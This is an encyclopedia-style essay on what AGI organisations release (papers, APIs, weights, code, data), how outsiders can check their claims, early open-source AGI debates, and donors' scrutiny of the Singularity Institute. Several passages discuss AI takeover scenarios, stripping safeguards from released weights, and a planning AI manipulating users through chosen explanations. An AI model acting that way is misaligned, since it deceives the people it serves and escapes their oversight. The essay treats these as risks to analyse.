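# Transparency and code release by organisations pursuing artificial general intelligence

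## What an AGI organisation can release, and what each release lets outsiders check

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Some companies, institutes and volunteer groups say they aim to build it. Each has had to decide whether to show other people the program itself, a written description, some test results, or nothing as the work proceeds. The choice matters because AGI could do a great deal of good or harm, and because outsiders can judge a group's progress only by what the group lets them see.

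AGI is a vague goal. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) defines it only as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra. At the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

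Fitzgerald and colleagues tried to list every AGI project in the world. They found 72 active ones in 37 countries, and about half of the projects published open-source code. The largest had over a hundred times as many staff as the smallest. They used only public information, so they would have missed any project that published nothing. They also excluded many projects that announced a focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it.

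### What there is to release

Most AI systems are now built by training. Programmers write source code, the instructions a computer follows. Part of that code feeds a model training data, a large body of text, images or other examples, and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output improves. Anyone with the weights and a little code to run them has the working system and can alter it by training it further. In an AGI project built on hand-written rules, by contrast, the source code is more or less the system.

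A developer that keeps all of this private can still publish a paper that describes its method and reports results, or stage a demonstration, such as a video or a live match. It can also sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' programs send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Many companies also publish a system card with each new model, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. An outside evaluator may run some of those tests, often under a contract with the developer. A model whose weights stay private is called a closed model, even if millions of people use it.

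In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged the options in six levels, from closed to open. At the first level, nobody outside the developer can use the system, and in some cases outsiders don't know that it exists. One of her examples was Google's image generator Imagen, which the company announced but did not release. Some organisations have a policy of nondisclosure by default, under which results stay internal unless someone decides to publish them. The second level is staged release, in which a developer publishes increasingly strong versions of a system and watches for harm between releases. The third is hosted access through a website or an app, and the fourth is API access, which allows more systematic study. At the fifth level, people can download the model. At the sixth, the developer publishes every component of the system.

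People disagree about how open particular systems are. Solaiman classed BLOOM, a language model built by more than a thousand researchers, as fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February with over a hundred expert contributors, classifies it one level lower because its licence restricts what people may do with it. Even a model that people can download can be of little use to them in practice. *Beyond Release* (2025), also by Solaiman and others, distinguishes release from access, which also depends on whether people have the computers and skill to use what a developer has released.

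### Why open weights are not open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, now has a separate definition for AI. It is stricter than the usage of companies and journalists, who often call any downloadable model "open source". Under OSI's definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make modification possible in practice, the developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what OSI calls "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

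Data information is a compromise that lets the developer withhold some training data. The developer has to describe all the data, including any it cannot share, explain how it obtained and filtered them, and list where other people can find or buy the rest. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* allows this because law and ethics rule out sharing some data. Some critics think the compromise gives up the most important part. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes their argument that weights encode the statistical properties of the data, so the data play the part that source code plays in ordinary software. Defenders cite privacy, licensing and consent. For example, a model trained on hospital records could never be open source if the developer had to publish the records.

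Prominent developers do not meet even the compromise. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases as of August 2026, and none ships the data recipe that OSI asks for. These are open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, usually without the training data or the full training code. Some releases outside this comparison are more complete. Mozilla's chief technology officer mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code for a national model. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists several more, including Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and the non-profit Ai2's OLMo, which he helped to build. He classes the better-known DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models as open-weight. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between because the company publishes much, but not all, of their data.

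Licences can restrict how people use a released model. Moonshot AI lets anyone download Kimi K3, but Lambert notes that companies selling access to it need a further agreement once they pass a $20 million revenue threshold, and no open-source licence has such a clause. Even an open-source licence does not make up for missing data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) says that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry an OSI-approved licence, but adds that this does not mean they meet the AI definition. Critics use the term "open-washing" for taking credit for openness while withholding what outsiders would need for real scrutiny.

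### Three things called openness

Even when the licence terms are clear, "open" can refer to several largely separate decisions. An organisation can disclose its method, so that others can understand and repeat the work. It can release the working system, so that others can use it. It can also disclose what the system does well, where it fails and what damage it might do. Solaiman groups the components of a release similarly, but warns that the groups overlap, since training data help both with rebuilding a model and with finding its biases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* makes finer distinctions, separating openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

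Many organisations are open about some things and closed about others. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights and training methods of its R1 model in January 2025, but not the data. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders know very little about how ChatGPT and Gemini were designed and trained, although hundreds of millions of people use them. A company could also publish a 200-page system card on a model's dangers without revealing how to build the model. It is therefore usually unhelpful to ask whether an organisation as a whole is open. A writer for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, similarly argued that AGI developers can set separate policies for technical information, such as code and data, and strategic information, such as goals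 and timelines.

### A program that learns any board game

Suppose a group announces a program that learns any board game to expert level. Given a rulebook, it practises against itself overnight and beats strong human players by morning. The announcement makes three claims that a sceptic would want to test: that the program plays at expert level, that it can do so in any board game, and that it learns to play rather than drawing on knowledge somebody put in beforehand.

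An outsider can learn little from a video of a system playing a game. She can see whether the moves are legal and good, but not how the system played in games that nobody filmed, or whether a person chose the moves. Solaiman describes the same problem with closed image generators, whose developers could show only animals or human silhouettes, leaving outsiders unable to judge how the system depicted people.

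A paper gives outsiders specific claims to examine. If it reports that a system won eight of ten games against an expert, with no draws, they can calculate that a player exactly as good as the expert would do at least that well about one time in eighteen (56 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of results). The score is therefore only suggestive. Outsiders can also ask who picked the games and how good the expert was. With enough money and staff, they can try to replicate the result from the paper's description alone. Success would be strong evidence, but if they fail, the organisation can reply, perhaps correctly, that they got some detail wrong.

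API access makes it much easier for an outsider to check a claim that a program can learn any game, because she can invent a game and show the rules to no one before submitting them. This is a held-out test, one whose questions the developer has not seen and cannot have trained on. If the program loses to a beginner the next morning, the claim is false. If it beats an expert, she has what Michaelov and colleagues call an existence proof, which shows that something behind the API can learn this game. They think closed models are fine for existence proofs and for producing answers that people can verify independently, such as a forced win that anyone can play through on a board. They advise against using closed models for most other scientific purposes.

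An outsider querying a program may not know what produces its answers. The program could be passing chess positions to an ordinary chess engine or to a human grandmaster. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. It also arises without any deception, because the software around a model can greatly change its results. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the goals of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

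She also cannot be sure of testing the same program twice. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test on prime numbers in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions have since gone offline, so nobody can rerun the comparison. Her own test won't stay useful for long either, because the group has a copy of her game once she submits it.

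Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders check most of what API access leaves uncertain. Suppose a group claims that its program can learn any game to expert strength overnight. With the weights, an outside tester can run a fixed copy offline for ten thousand games, which rules out hidden help from a human expert. She can also see the probability the model gives to each possible move, which APIs often hide, and study its internal workings. But the weights are only the result of training. If the group releases them as they stood after practice on twelve games, she can confirm expert strength at those twelve but can't train the program on a thirteenth, because the group has kept the training code. An API that let her submit a new game for overnight practice would be more useful for testing whether the program can learn any game.

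With the training code, she can run the practice herself on a new game and check the program for shortcuts, such as a hand-written library of chess openings. She may not be able to afford the computing, and if her run fails, the group can object that she used too little of it. If the program starts from a model already trained on millions of recorded human games, the code alone won't show her whether those records include a game much like hers. If she has the data too, she can search it for similar games. She can also delete every trace of chess, retrain the program and see whether it still reaches expert level at chess. This tests the claim that the program "learns" more directly than anything else on the list.

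A release that helps the sceptic also helps imitators who want to build the same program. It also helps people who want to misuse the program, either by cheating in online tournaments for prize money or by applying its planning ability to harmful ends outside board games.

| Release | What an imitator gets | What a misuser gets |
|---|---|---|
| Video | A reason to think it can be done, if the video is honest | Nothing |
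| Paper | The idea, with the programming and training still to do | Little, without an imitator's skills |
| API access | Recorded moves on which to train a copy | A way to cheat until the group closes the account |
| Weights | A finished player to build on, with no training bill | The same way to cheat, with nobody watching |
| Code | The method, ready to run | The means to train a version for other ends, given enough computing |
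| Code with data | Everything needed to rebuild the program | The same, plus control over what the program learns from |

The step from API access to releasing weights is the most disputed because it cannot be undone. A company that runs an API can watch for abuse, limit how fast people use the model and cut off their access. Once weights are released, hosting sites can take down their copies, but no one can recall the copies on other people's disks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that users can remove a model's safeguards much more easily once they have the weights. Plans for a gradual release can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked twelve days after the service opened.

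Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. Free chess engines have been stronger than any human for years, so a chess cheat gains almost nothing from the group's weights, but a cheat at an obscure game with no engine gains a lot. Considering marginal risk helps people avoid blaming a release for harms that would have happened anyway, but a series of releases can each add an acceptably small risk and together add a large one. Releasing the weights also has benefits, because many more people can look for flaws in the program, and someone with little money can adapt it to a game the group never cared about.

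The materials that would do most to convince the sceptic would also help anyone who wants to copy or misuse the system. If the group withholds them, the sceptic has to rely on its word and reputation. Real organisations ask for that kind of trust too. When Brockman spoke of the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society pointed out. Since the small institutes of 2000, AGI organisations have faced the questions of whether a group with a working system should release it and, if it does not, what anyone should believe about the system.

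## The first AGI groups and the argument over open code, 2000 to 2012

In the 2000s, a few small companies, university researchers and non-profits were openly trying to build AGI. None came close, but they argued about whether a group that succeeded should publish its code, and people still use many of their arguments.

### What the early groups published

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The non-profit aimed to build "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AGI that would reliably act for humanity's benefit. It mostly published essays about how such a system should work.

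Other groups had working programs. Ben Goertzel's company Novamente developed a proprietary AGI system and took on commercial contracts. Pei Wang, a researcher at Temple University, built the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). It attaches two numbers to each statement, one for how strongly the evidence supports it and one for how much confidence to place in that figure. With one black raven as evidence, the statement "ravens are black" gets a high strength and a low confidence. With a thousand, both are high. Wang released a version called OpenNARS under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use and change the code but requires people who distribute a changed version to share their code.

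Doug Lenat founded the Cyc project in 1984 to build a huge collection of common-sense facts and software to reason from them. Its staff wrote the facts by hand. Cycorp, the Texas company that later took over the project, released a small part of the collection for free as OpenCyc in 2002 and kept the rest. Peter Voss's company Adaptive AI published a theory of general intelligence while developing its own system commercially. Practice varied among the projects in *AGI -- Artificial General Intelligence*, an online list last dated 2009. PolyScheme had published many papers but no source code, while CLARION offered its code without making clear how others could legally use it.

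### Yudkowsky's practical objections

In July 2001, someone on a mailing list asked why the Singularity Institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers develop software together, and suggested that ten or twenty part-time programmers might get some useful work done. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that the institute might well open-source some of its tools, but that the AI itself didn't seem suited to open-source development. He had once planned an open-source AI, but changed his mind after reading Eric S. Raymond, a programmer who wrote about why open-source projects succeed.

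He gave three reasons. Open source works best when people already understand what they are building. The volunteers who wrote the operating system Linux, for example, could imitate an older one, Unix, but there was no existing AGI to copy. Volunteers are also hard to attract without running code that does something impressive, and an AGI might need a great deal of programming before it could do anything. Finally, open-source contributors coordinate loosely, whereas he thought an AI would need a very tightly knit team, especially early on.

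These reasons are all about how to get an AGI built, not about danger. They would mostly stop applying once somebody had built one, because later programmers would have running code that did something impressive and could follow its example. They also don't count against publishing code for other people to read, since a tightly knit team can post its work online regularly and ignore all suggestions.

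The safety objection to releasing code is weak while the code does nothing, but it grows stronger as the code approaches a working AGI, because anyone with a copy could then run it. Yudkowsky came to argue that an AI's designers must follow strict constraints to avoid a disaster for humanity, and a stranger with the code could ignore them. By December 2009, the institute's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* was offering research on decision theory and "other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", which implies that the institute considered other aspects dangerous.

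### Hibbard's case for open source

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the fullest early case for openness in a short 2008 paper, *Open Source AI*. He expected that under existing laws, superintelligent machines would do every job better than people, leaving everyone unemployed and the machines' owners enormously rich. He thought people should worry about a small group using AI to rule everyone else, as well as about AI turning on humanity.

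Hibbard argues for transparency by comparing AI builders to elected officials and company directors. Such representatives make decisions for people who can't make those decisions themselves, and are sometimes tempted to serve their own interests instead. Societies limit this corruption by letting people see what their representatives are doing. Hibbard argues that the people who build superhuman AI, and those who pay for it, represent all of humanity whether they like it or not, because the results will affect everyone, and that the temptation to abuse this position would be intense. He therefore wanted law and public opinion to treat AI builders as humanity's agents and require them to publish their designs.

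He also thought that more readers would find more mistakes. Yudkowsky hoped to design an AI with a mathematical proof that it would stay friendly as it changed itself. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he only wanted to prove that the AI's intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard replied that intentions have to be carried out in the physical world, so a proof about intentions would need a proof about achievements too.

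That last step doesn't seem to follow, because a programmer can prove that a chess program always picks the move it rates highest without proving that it will ever win a game. But Hibbard's conclusion doesn't depend on it. If a proof is impossible, he says, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws in the design. If somebody produces a proof, it may contain errors, and others will need the code to check that the program meets the proof's assumptions.

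Hibbard also made a political argument for open designs. He expected a fierce public debate about AI and thought open designs would reassure people that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decision. He was puzzled that the Singularity Institute's leader had expressed contempt for politics but wanted strict constraints on how people built AI, because he could not see who except governments would enforce them. He asked whether the institute meant to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments could react.

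Hibbard accepts that humanity has probably benefited from secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons, but he thinks AI is different. Weapons are only good for killing people and destroying things, so the elites who control them lose wealth and legitimacy by using them. An elite that used AI selfishly would gain power without losing productive capacity. It could also use its AI to stop anyone else from building one, which is much harder to do with a bomb.

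This is a good argument against trusting a small group with a secret AGI, but a weaker one for giving everyone the code. If the first AI to run can block all the others, then after a public release the winner may be whoever is in the greatest hurry to run the code.

### Would well-meaning builders stay ahead?

Hibbard admitted that open code might help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AIs. He argued that benign and competent people should outcompete them, and that the AIs these competent people build should help stop the harmful ones. He expected liberal democracies to build AGI first because they led in science and technology, and he expected voters to keep their governments honest.

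This requires time, and in a fast takeoff an AI would go from human level to vastly superhuman before anyone could respond. Hibbard thought the change would take years or even decades, because a brain has to learn intelligent behaviour by interacting with the world. But people can copy software, so if one AI spends ten years learning about the world, a million copies can start with everything it learned. Hibbard had better grounds for predicting that people would get to know weaker AIs first, including ones they could talk to, and that this would start a serious political debate.

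The plan also requires the well-meaning builders to stay ahead of rivals who have the same code, so their lead would have to come from something else, such as more computers or more skilled staff. Hibbard relied on democratic governments, which he said controlled far greater technological resources than any other institution. But those resources would help only if governments used them to stay ahead in AGI. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found only two AGI projects based solely in a government, both in China, and saw no sign that any government was pursuing AGI aggressively for strategic advantage. More than half of the projects they found were at least partly in private companies.

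Even a large lead might not be enough. If the benign side had a hundred times the computing power of everyone else, but a small group with modest computers could use the released system to design a new disease, the lead would help only if the benign side's defences worked in time. Aguirre (2025), in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, argues that the guardrails on an AGI would be "as good as gone" the moment it became widely available, whether through a deliberate release or a breach. If he is right, anyone could turn one of Hibbard's protective AIs into the kind of AI it was meant to stop.

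Hibbard also cited his own experience with Vis5D, which he released in 1989 and calls the first open-source system for 3-D visualisation. None of his fears about releasing it came true, and its users constantly surprised him with their generosity. He calls this evidence anecdotal. It does suggest that open projects can attract helpful people, but Vis5D was software for drawing pictures of data, and even a very malicious user couldn't have done much harm with it.

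### OpenCog and the missing parts

Hibbard credited the Singularity Institute with sponsoring OpenCog, an open-source AI project. It did so under Goertzel, who had become its director of research in early 2007. OpenCog began in 2008, using ideas and code from Novamente. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI was a poor fit for open source seven years before his institute sponsored the project.

OpenCog stores knowledge as a network in which a link can join several items, and its parts all work on this network. One of the most important parts was Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a method for reasoning from uncertain statements. *AGI -- Artificial General Intelligence* rates OpenCog as the most advanced open-source system of its type, but describes it as a collection of parts that people could assemble into a working system only "with some considerable difficulty".

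In November 2009 a programmer downloaded the code, thinking he might contribute. About a year and a half later, he complained on LessWrong, a discussion forum with close ties to the Singularity Institute, that huge components were missing because they belonged to Novamente. He said outsiders could not compile the code into a working program or do anything else with it. He accused Goertzel of holding back the key components until somebody paid for their release.

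One of OpenCog's leaders called the accusations "spurious and bizzare". He said the project's wiki had detailed instructions for compiling the code, and the team had released all the major features as it cleaned them up during 2008 and 2009. It had written some other features for Novamente in a hurry, to meet commercial contracts, and found it easier to rewrite them than to release them. Code from closed projects had arrived in stages, he said, but the core framework had always compiled and worked without it. Another contributor said OpenCog could run a virtual pet and that a laboratory in China was using it to control a robot.

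The critic then clarified that he was describing the code as of November 2009. He remembered it looking mostly empty, with comments about pieces that Novamente had not yet released. He had never asked the team for help. He accepted that things might have improved, and OpenCog's defenders apologised for the harsh tone of their replies.

The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. A framework can compile and run while important parts of the system are still missing, and according to the 2009 project list, the developers were still moving PLN into OpenCog. The critic was probably wrong that nobody could run the code, or at least he hadn't tried very hard. But his experience supports two of Yudkowsky's practical points from 2001. The code did little that would impress a newcomer, and he concluded that he would have to join the inner circle to contribute.

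### Four conditions, and the odds on them

A more basic disagreement appeared on LessWrong in December 2010, in the comments on the post *Best career models for doing research?* One commenter wrote that open-source AGI would be disastrous, because publishing the code of a nearly finished AGI would let other people launch it as well as look for errors. Many groups, rather than one, would each decide whether they had taken enough safety precautions, and the hastiest would win. If ten groups had the code and each independently had a 10% chance of launching too early, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%.

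The commenter preferred to let trustworthy people study the code somewhere they could not take it away. This would provide some of the extra readers Hibbard wanted, but a group that revealed it had an AGI would still become a target for spies and attackers.

A second commenter replied that we should most fear a disreputable organisation gaining a large and lasting advantage from AI, and that sharing code makes this less likely because it spreads power. The first commenter answered that sharing code helps only if four conditions hold, and gave a probability for each.

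| Condition | Probability | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI ever "fooms", or improves itself explosively | 0.4 | The first group to launch leaves everyone else behind |
| Enforced sharing stops bad organisations from adding secret improvements to open code | 0.2 | They have everyone's work as well as their own |
| Competing AIs remain in a stable balance of power at every stage | 0.05 | One AI overpowers the others |
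| Nobody can make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable | 0.5 | Reckless groups overtake careful ones |

The commenter did not multiply these figures. Their product is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one in 500. Multiplying is correct only if the conditions are independent, meaning that learning that one holds would not change the odds of the others, and they almost certainly aren't. If competing AIs stay in balance at every stage, then presumably none has exploded in power, and no reckless group has pulled far ahead by accepting unstable goals. If the third condition guarantees the first and fourth, only the second and third figures matter, and the chance that all four conditions hold rises to 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or one in 100.

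The chance that all four conditions hold could be higher still if a stable balance of power would exist only in a world that successfully enforced sharing. But it can't exceed the chance of the least likely condition, which is 0.05, so assuming independence makes the total at most 25 times too low. If the conditions tend to exclude each other, the chance could be as low as zero. Either way, someone who accepts the four figures should think openness is unlikely to help. The total is low mostly because of the 0.05 for a stable balance of power, for which the commenter gave no calculation or evidence.

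The defender of openness disagreed with most of the analysis. The second figure implied an 80% chance that some bad organisation would keep its improvements secret. The defender thought this far too low, because some organisations were bound to keep their code secret, which makes the second condition even less likely to hold. But the defender also denied that openness needs all four conditions to help, and claimed only that power would be more evenly spread with open code than without it. To test that claim, we would have to compare the chance of a bad outcome under openness with the chance under secrecy, and the four figures don't cover secrecy. If secret development almost always ended badly, openness could be the better choice even with poor odds.

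They also disagreed about whether ordinary software is a useful guide. The defender pointed out that people can "fork" an open project by copying its code and developing it separately. Programmers had recently done this to create LibreOffice because they feared that Oracle would mistreat users of the office software it had taken over. The critic replied that having your own copy keeps you from being left without good software, but does not stop other people from running software that harms you. The defender thought a copy could help with that too, since people with a capable AI could anticipate attacks and build defences. Like Hibbard's plan, this depends on defenders having enough time.

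### Secrecy as a warning sign

In another LessWrong discussion, a critic of openness argued that when well-meaning groups share their code, they give bad groups an advantage, since the bad groups can read everybody's code while nobody reads theirs. A defender of openness replied that secrecy is a reason to distrust a group. Well-meaning developers, the defender argued, want to find each other and cooperate so that they reach AGI first. Anyone can claim good intentions, so a convincing signal has to involve a sacrifice, such as giving away valuable code. Other developers will suspect a group that shares nothing of being selfish, and won't help it. On this view, bad groups get some free code but lose much more by being left out of the cooperation.

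Sharing code signals good intentions only if it is harder for selfish groups than for well-meaning ones, and it may not be. A selfish group whose code is worthless loses nothing by publishing it, and a well-meaning group that fears misuse has a good reason to keep its code private. Secrecy is therefore some evidence of selfishness, but much weaker evidence when the group has something dangerous.

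Another participant worried less about bad people than about good people who make mistakes, arguing that good people want to decide what the whole universe should be like, while bad people only want to rule the Earth for a while. If that is the main danger, outside criticism is especially valuable, but so is keeping unfinished code away from well-meaning people who might run it too soon.

In their 2012 paper *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and his OpenCog colleague Joel Pitt say that openness is probably preferable, but they call this an intuition and admit that terrorists might adapt an open AGI project into something terribly destructive. They distrust self-appointed elites, even saintly ones. Keeping code secret also doesn't guarantee that it will stay with the people who made that decision, because outsiders can seize control of the project by force,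 someone can corrupt its leaders, or a member can defect and take the work along.

They also point out that much knowledge about dangerous technologies is already public and that terrorists make little use of it, apparently because people who join terrorist groups tend to lack the engineering skills. This is reassuring about something like OpenCog in 2009, which an interested programmer could not get working, but less so about a finished AGI, which would need less skill to run and might supply much of the skill that terrorists lack.

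Hibbard wanted governments to supervise AI, but Goertzel and Pitt doubted that governments could restrain it. They thought a ban would be hard to enforce because an AGI project, unlike a nuclear test, would be difficult to detect from other countries. A failed ban could also leave the work to governments that cared less about ethics. Goertzel and Pitt recommended developing AGI sooner rather than later, before better computers and tools let less scrupulous groups rush ahead by brute force.

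### How many projects published their code

These arguments do not seem to have led to a common practice. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed AGI projects in 2017 and repeated the survey with Fitzgerald and Boddy in 2020. Of the 72 projects active in 2020, 33 had code that anyone could download, 5 offered code on request, and 34 had none that the researchers could find.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found that 46% of AGI projects had open code in 2020, the same share as in 2017. The original 2017 list had given a higher figure, 56% (25 of 45 projects), but it had missed many small private firms that the later survey found by searching more widely, including in a database of companies. Adding the missed projects that were already active in 2017 brought that year's count to 32 open projects out of 70. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that recent debates about what AI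 researchers should publish, which had grown since OpenAI's founding in 2015, had not yet had much effect on AGI projects.

Academic projects were much more likely to publish code than those in private companies (11 of 15, compared with 14 of 39). Some projects, including Goertzel's later venture SingularityNET, said they wanted to make AGI research accessible to everyone. Cycorp offered code on request to attract customers. The Human Brain Project, a large European research consortium, worried that armed forces might use open code for harmful purposes.

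The true share of open projects was probably somewhat lower than 46%, because secretive projects are harder to find. The 2020 survey found six projects that had been active by 2017 but not publicly visible, and the researchers guessed that about six more might be hidden in 2020. If none of those six hidden projects published code, the share would be 33 out of 78, or 42%. The definition of openness was also generous, since a project counted as open if it had published any of its AGI code. OpenCog would therefore have qualified even if its critic had been right about the missing parts.

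## How donors judged an institute whose work they could not check, 2011 to 2024

Donors to the Singularity Institute had less evidence to judge it by than programmers curious about OpenCog, who could download the code. The institute had doubted since 2001 that AGI was suited to open-source development, and it mainly produced essays and, later, mathematics about how to make a future AGI safe. Few people could judge the quality of this work. In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2018 it decided to keep most of its research secret.

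### Karnofsky's tests

GiveWell recommends charities to donors based on evidence that they do good, and its followers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but that he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He added in the comments that he preferred projects with tangible results in the short or medium term, because donors can hold them to account more easily and their staff get more reality checks.

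In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed the institute by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute and a programmer who had helped create Skype. Karnofsky asked whether the institute had produced any papers or tools that were likely to make AI safer (transcript in Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn said he knew little about its research output, and he thought it had contributed most by pointing out the problem.

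Karnofsky then proposed a test. If the institute's staff had unique insights into AGI, they should be able to produce something useful along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software. Selling it would bring in money and prestige, and show whether their ideas worked. Tallinn replied that this was like requiring a cure for a terminal disease to also be useful for something else. His analogy is a fair reason not to dismiss research that leads to no products, but it doesn't help a donor tell good research from bad. When Karnofsky said he was struggling to evaluate the team, Tallinn could only vouch that its members were very intelligent and immersed in the problem.

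Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that their attempts to defuse it would set it off. He thought the institute's concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened.

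A year later, Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. GiveWell would not recommend the institute, and he thought withholding money would probably do more for its mission than donating. He had read most of the institute's publications, and he also judged it by several things a donor could check without being an AI researcher.

One was whether impressive people endorsed the institute's arguments. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had never seen either man endorse its specific views, and he suspected both disagreed with them. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil seemed to think safety would come from transparency and strong institutions.

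Karnofsky also looked for signs that the staff were willing to find out whether they were wrong. The institute's goals were either basic, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, and he wanted to see evidence of this in successful companies, prestigious awards or clear innovations.

He also worried about the institute's record as an organisation. Its staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI research. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080, and he had found no satisfactory public explanation.

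His last test was whether the institute had written its arguments down clearly, and he listed three objections that he thought it had never properly answered. He thought that building an AGI the institute believed to be friendly would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the reasoning, because nobody could have tested the theory by experiment. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the idea of friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant.

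Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute ignored what he called "tool" AI. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. An AGI could work out which action would best achieve a goal and show it to a person instead of carrying it out. He thought this would be much safer than the independent agents the institute had in mind, and closer to how most software already worked.

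These tests can't show whether a theory about AI is true, since a well-run charity with famous supporters can still be wrong. But the institute hoped to build a safe AGI before anyone else built a dangerous one, which would take an extremely capable organisation, so signs of ordinary incompetence were relevant. Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies that the institute had officially approved, and said that better endorsements or achievements might also change his mind.

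### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft and told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour. In the comments, Muehlhauser added that his recent improvements, such as a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping, came from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

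In a longer reply, Muehlhauser defended some of the institute's choices. He said that commercial products would have distracted it from its mission, and that quick feedback is hard to get when forecasting thirty years ahead. The institute had concentrated on building a community because it needed money and recruits before it could put together a research team. He agreed that it lacked impressive endorsements, but said it hadn't tried very hard to get them. He also said it had won court judgments against the two former employees who took the money, and that at least three people now checked the accounts regularly.

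Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) responded to the technical objection by arguing that a program that plans for people would need much the same machinery as one that acts by itself, and would have its own dangers. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, people might be unable to check that the protein would work and would have to trust the program. Telling the program to give only plans that people understand could also go wrong, because it would then choose explanations for their effect on the user.

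Yudkowsky also denied that the institute had been negligent in not discussing tool AI. Pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not seen it as the obvious solution either, and other respectable thinkers had each proposed something different. This is a good reply to Karnofsky's test of clear arguments. A critic can nearly always find an objection that a small group hasn't answered, so a gap in the group's writing is a bad sign only if it should have expected the objection.

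Yudkowsky added that comparing the safety of AI designs requires special skills that take years to build. He did not want to exclude everyone else from the discussion. But if he was right, donors were in a difficult position, since many of the people best able to judge the institute's work would be working there or hoping to.

Karnofsky responded that the institute's defenders had made its mission sound broader, and that a broader mission called for a more impressive organisation. Donors can check whether a group with one narrow task delivers the specific results it promised. They need much more confidence in the people at a group that will do whatever seems likely to reduce the risk from AI, because such a group can't promise much in advance.

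### What changed his mind

GiveWell's work on more speculative causes grew into Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky led. In October 2013 he interviewed Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky again. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him asking who at MIRI was doing what.

By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the risk itself. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled having assumed that the relevant experts had strong reasons for not worrying about AI, probably including the difference between tools and agents. After getting to know AI researchers better, he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. This weakens his endorsement test, because experts' silence is weak evidence if nobody has studied the question.

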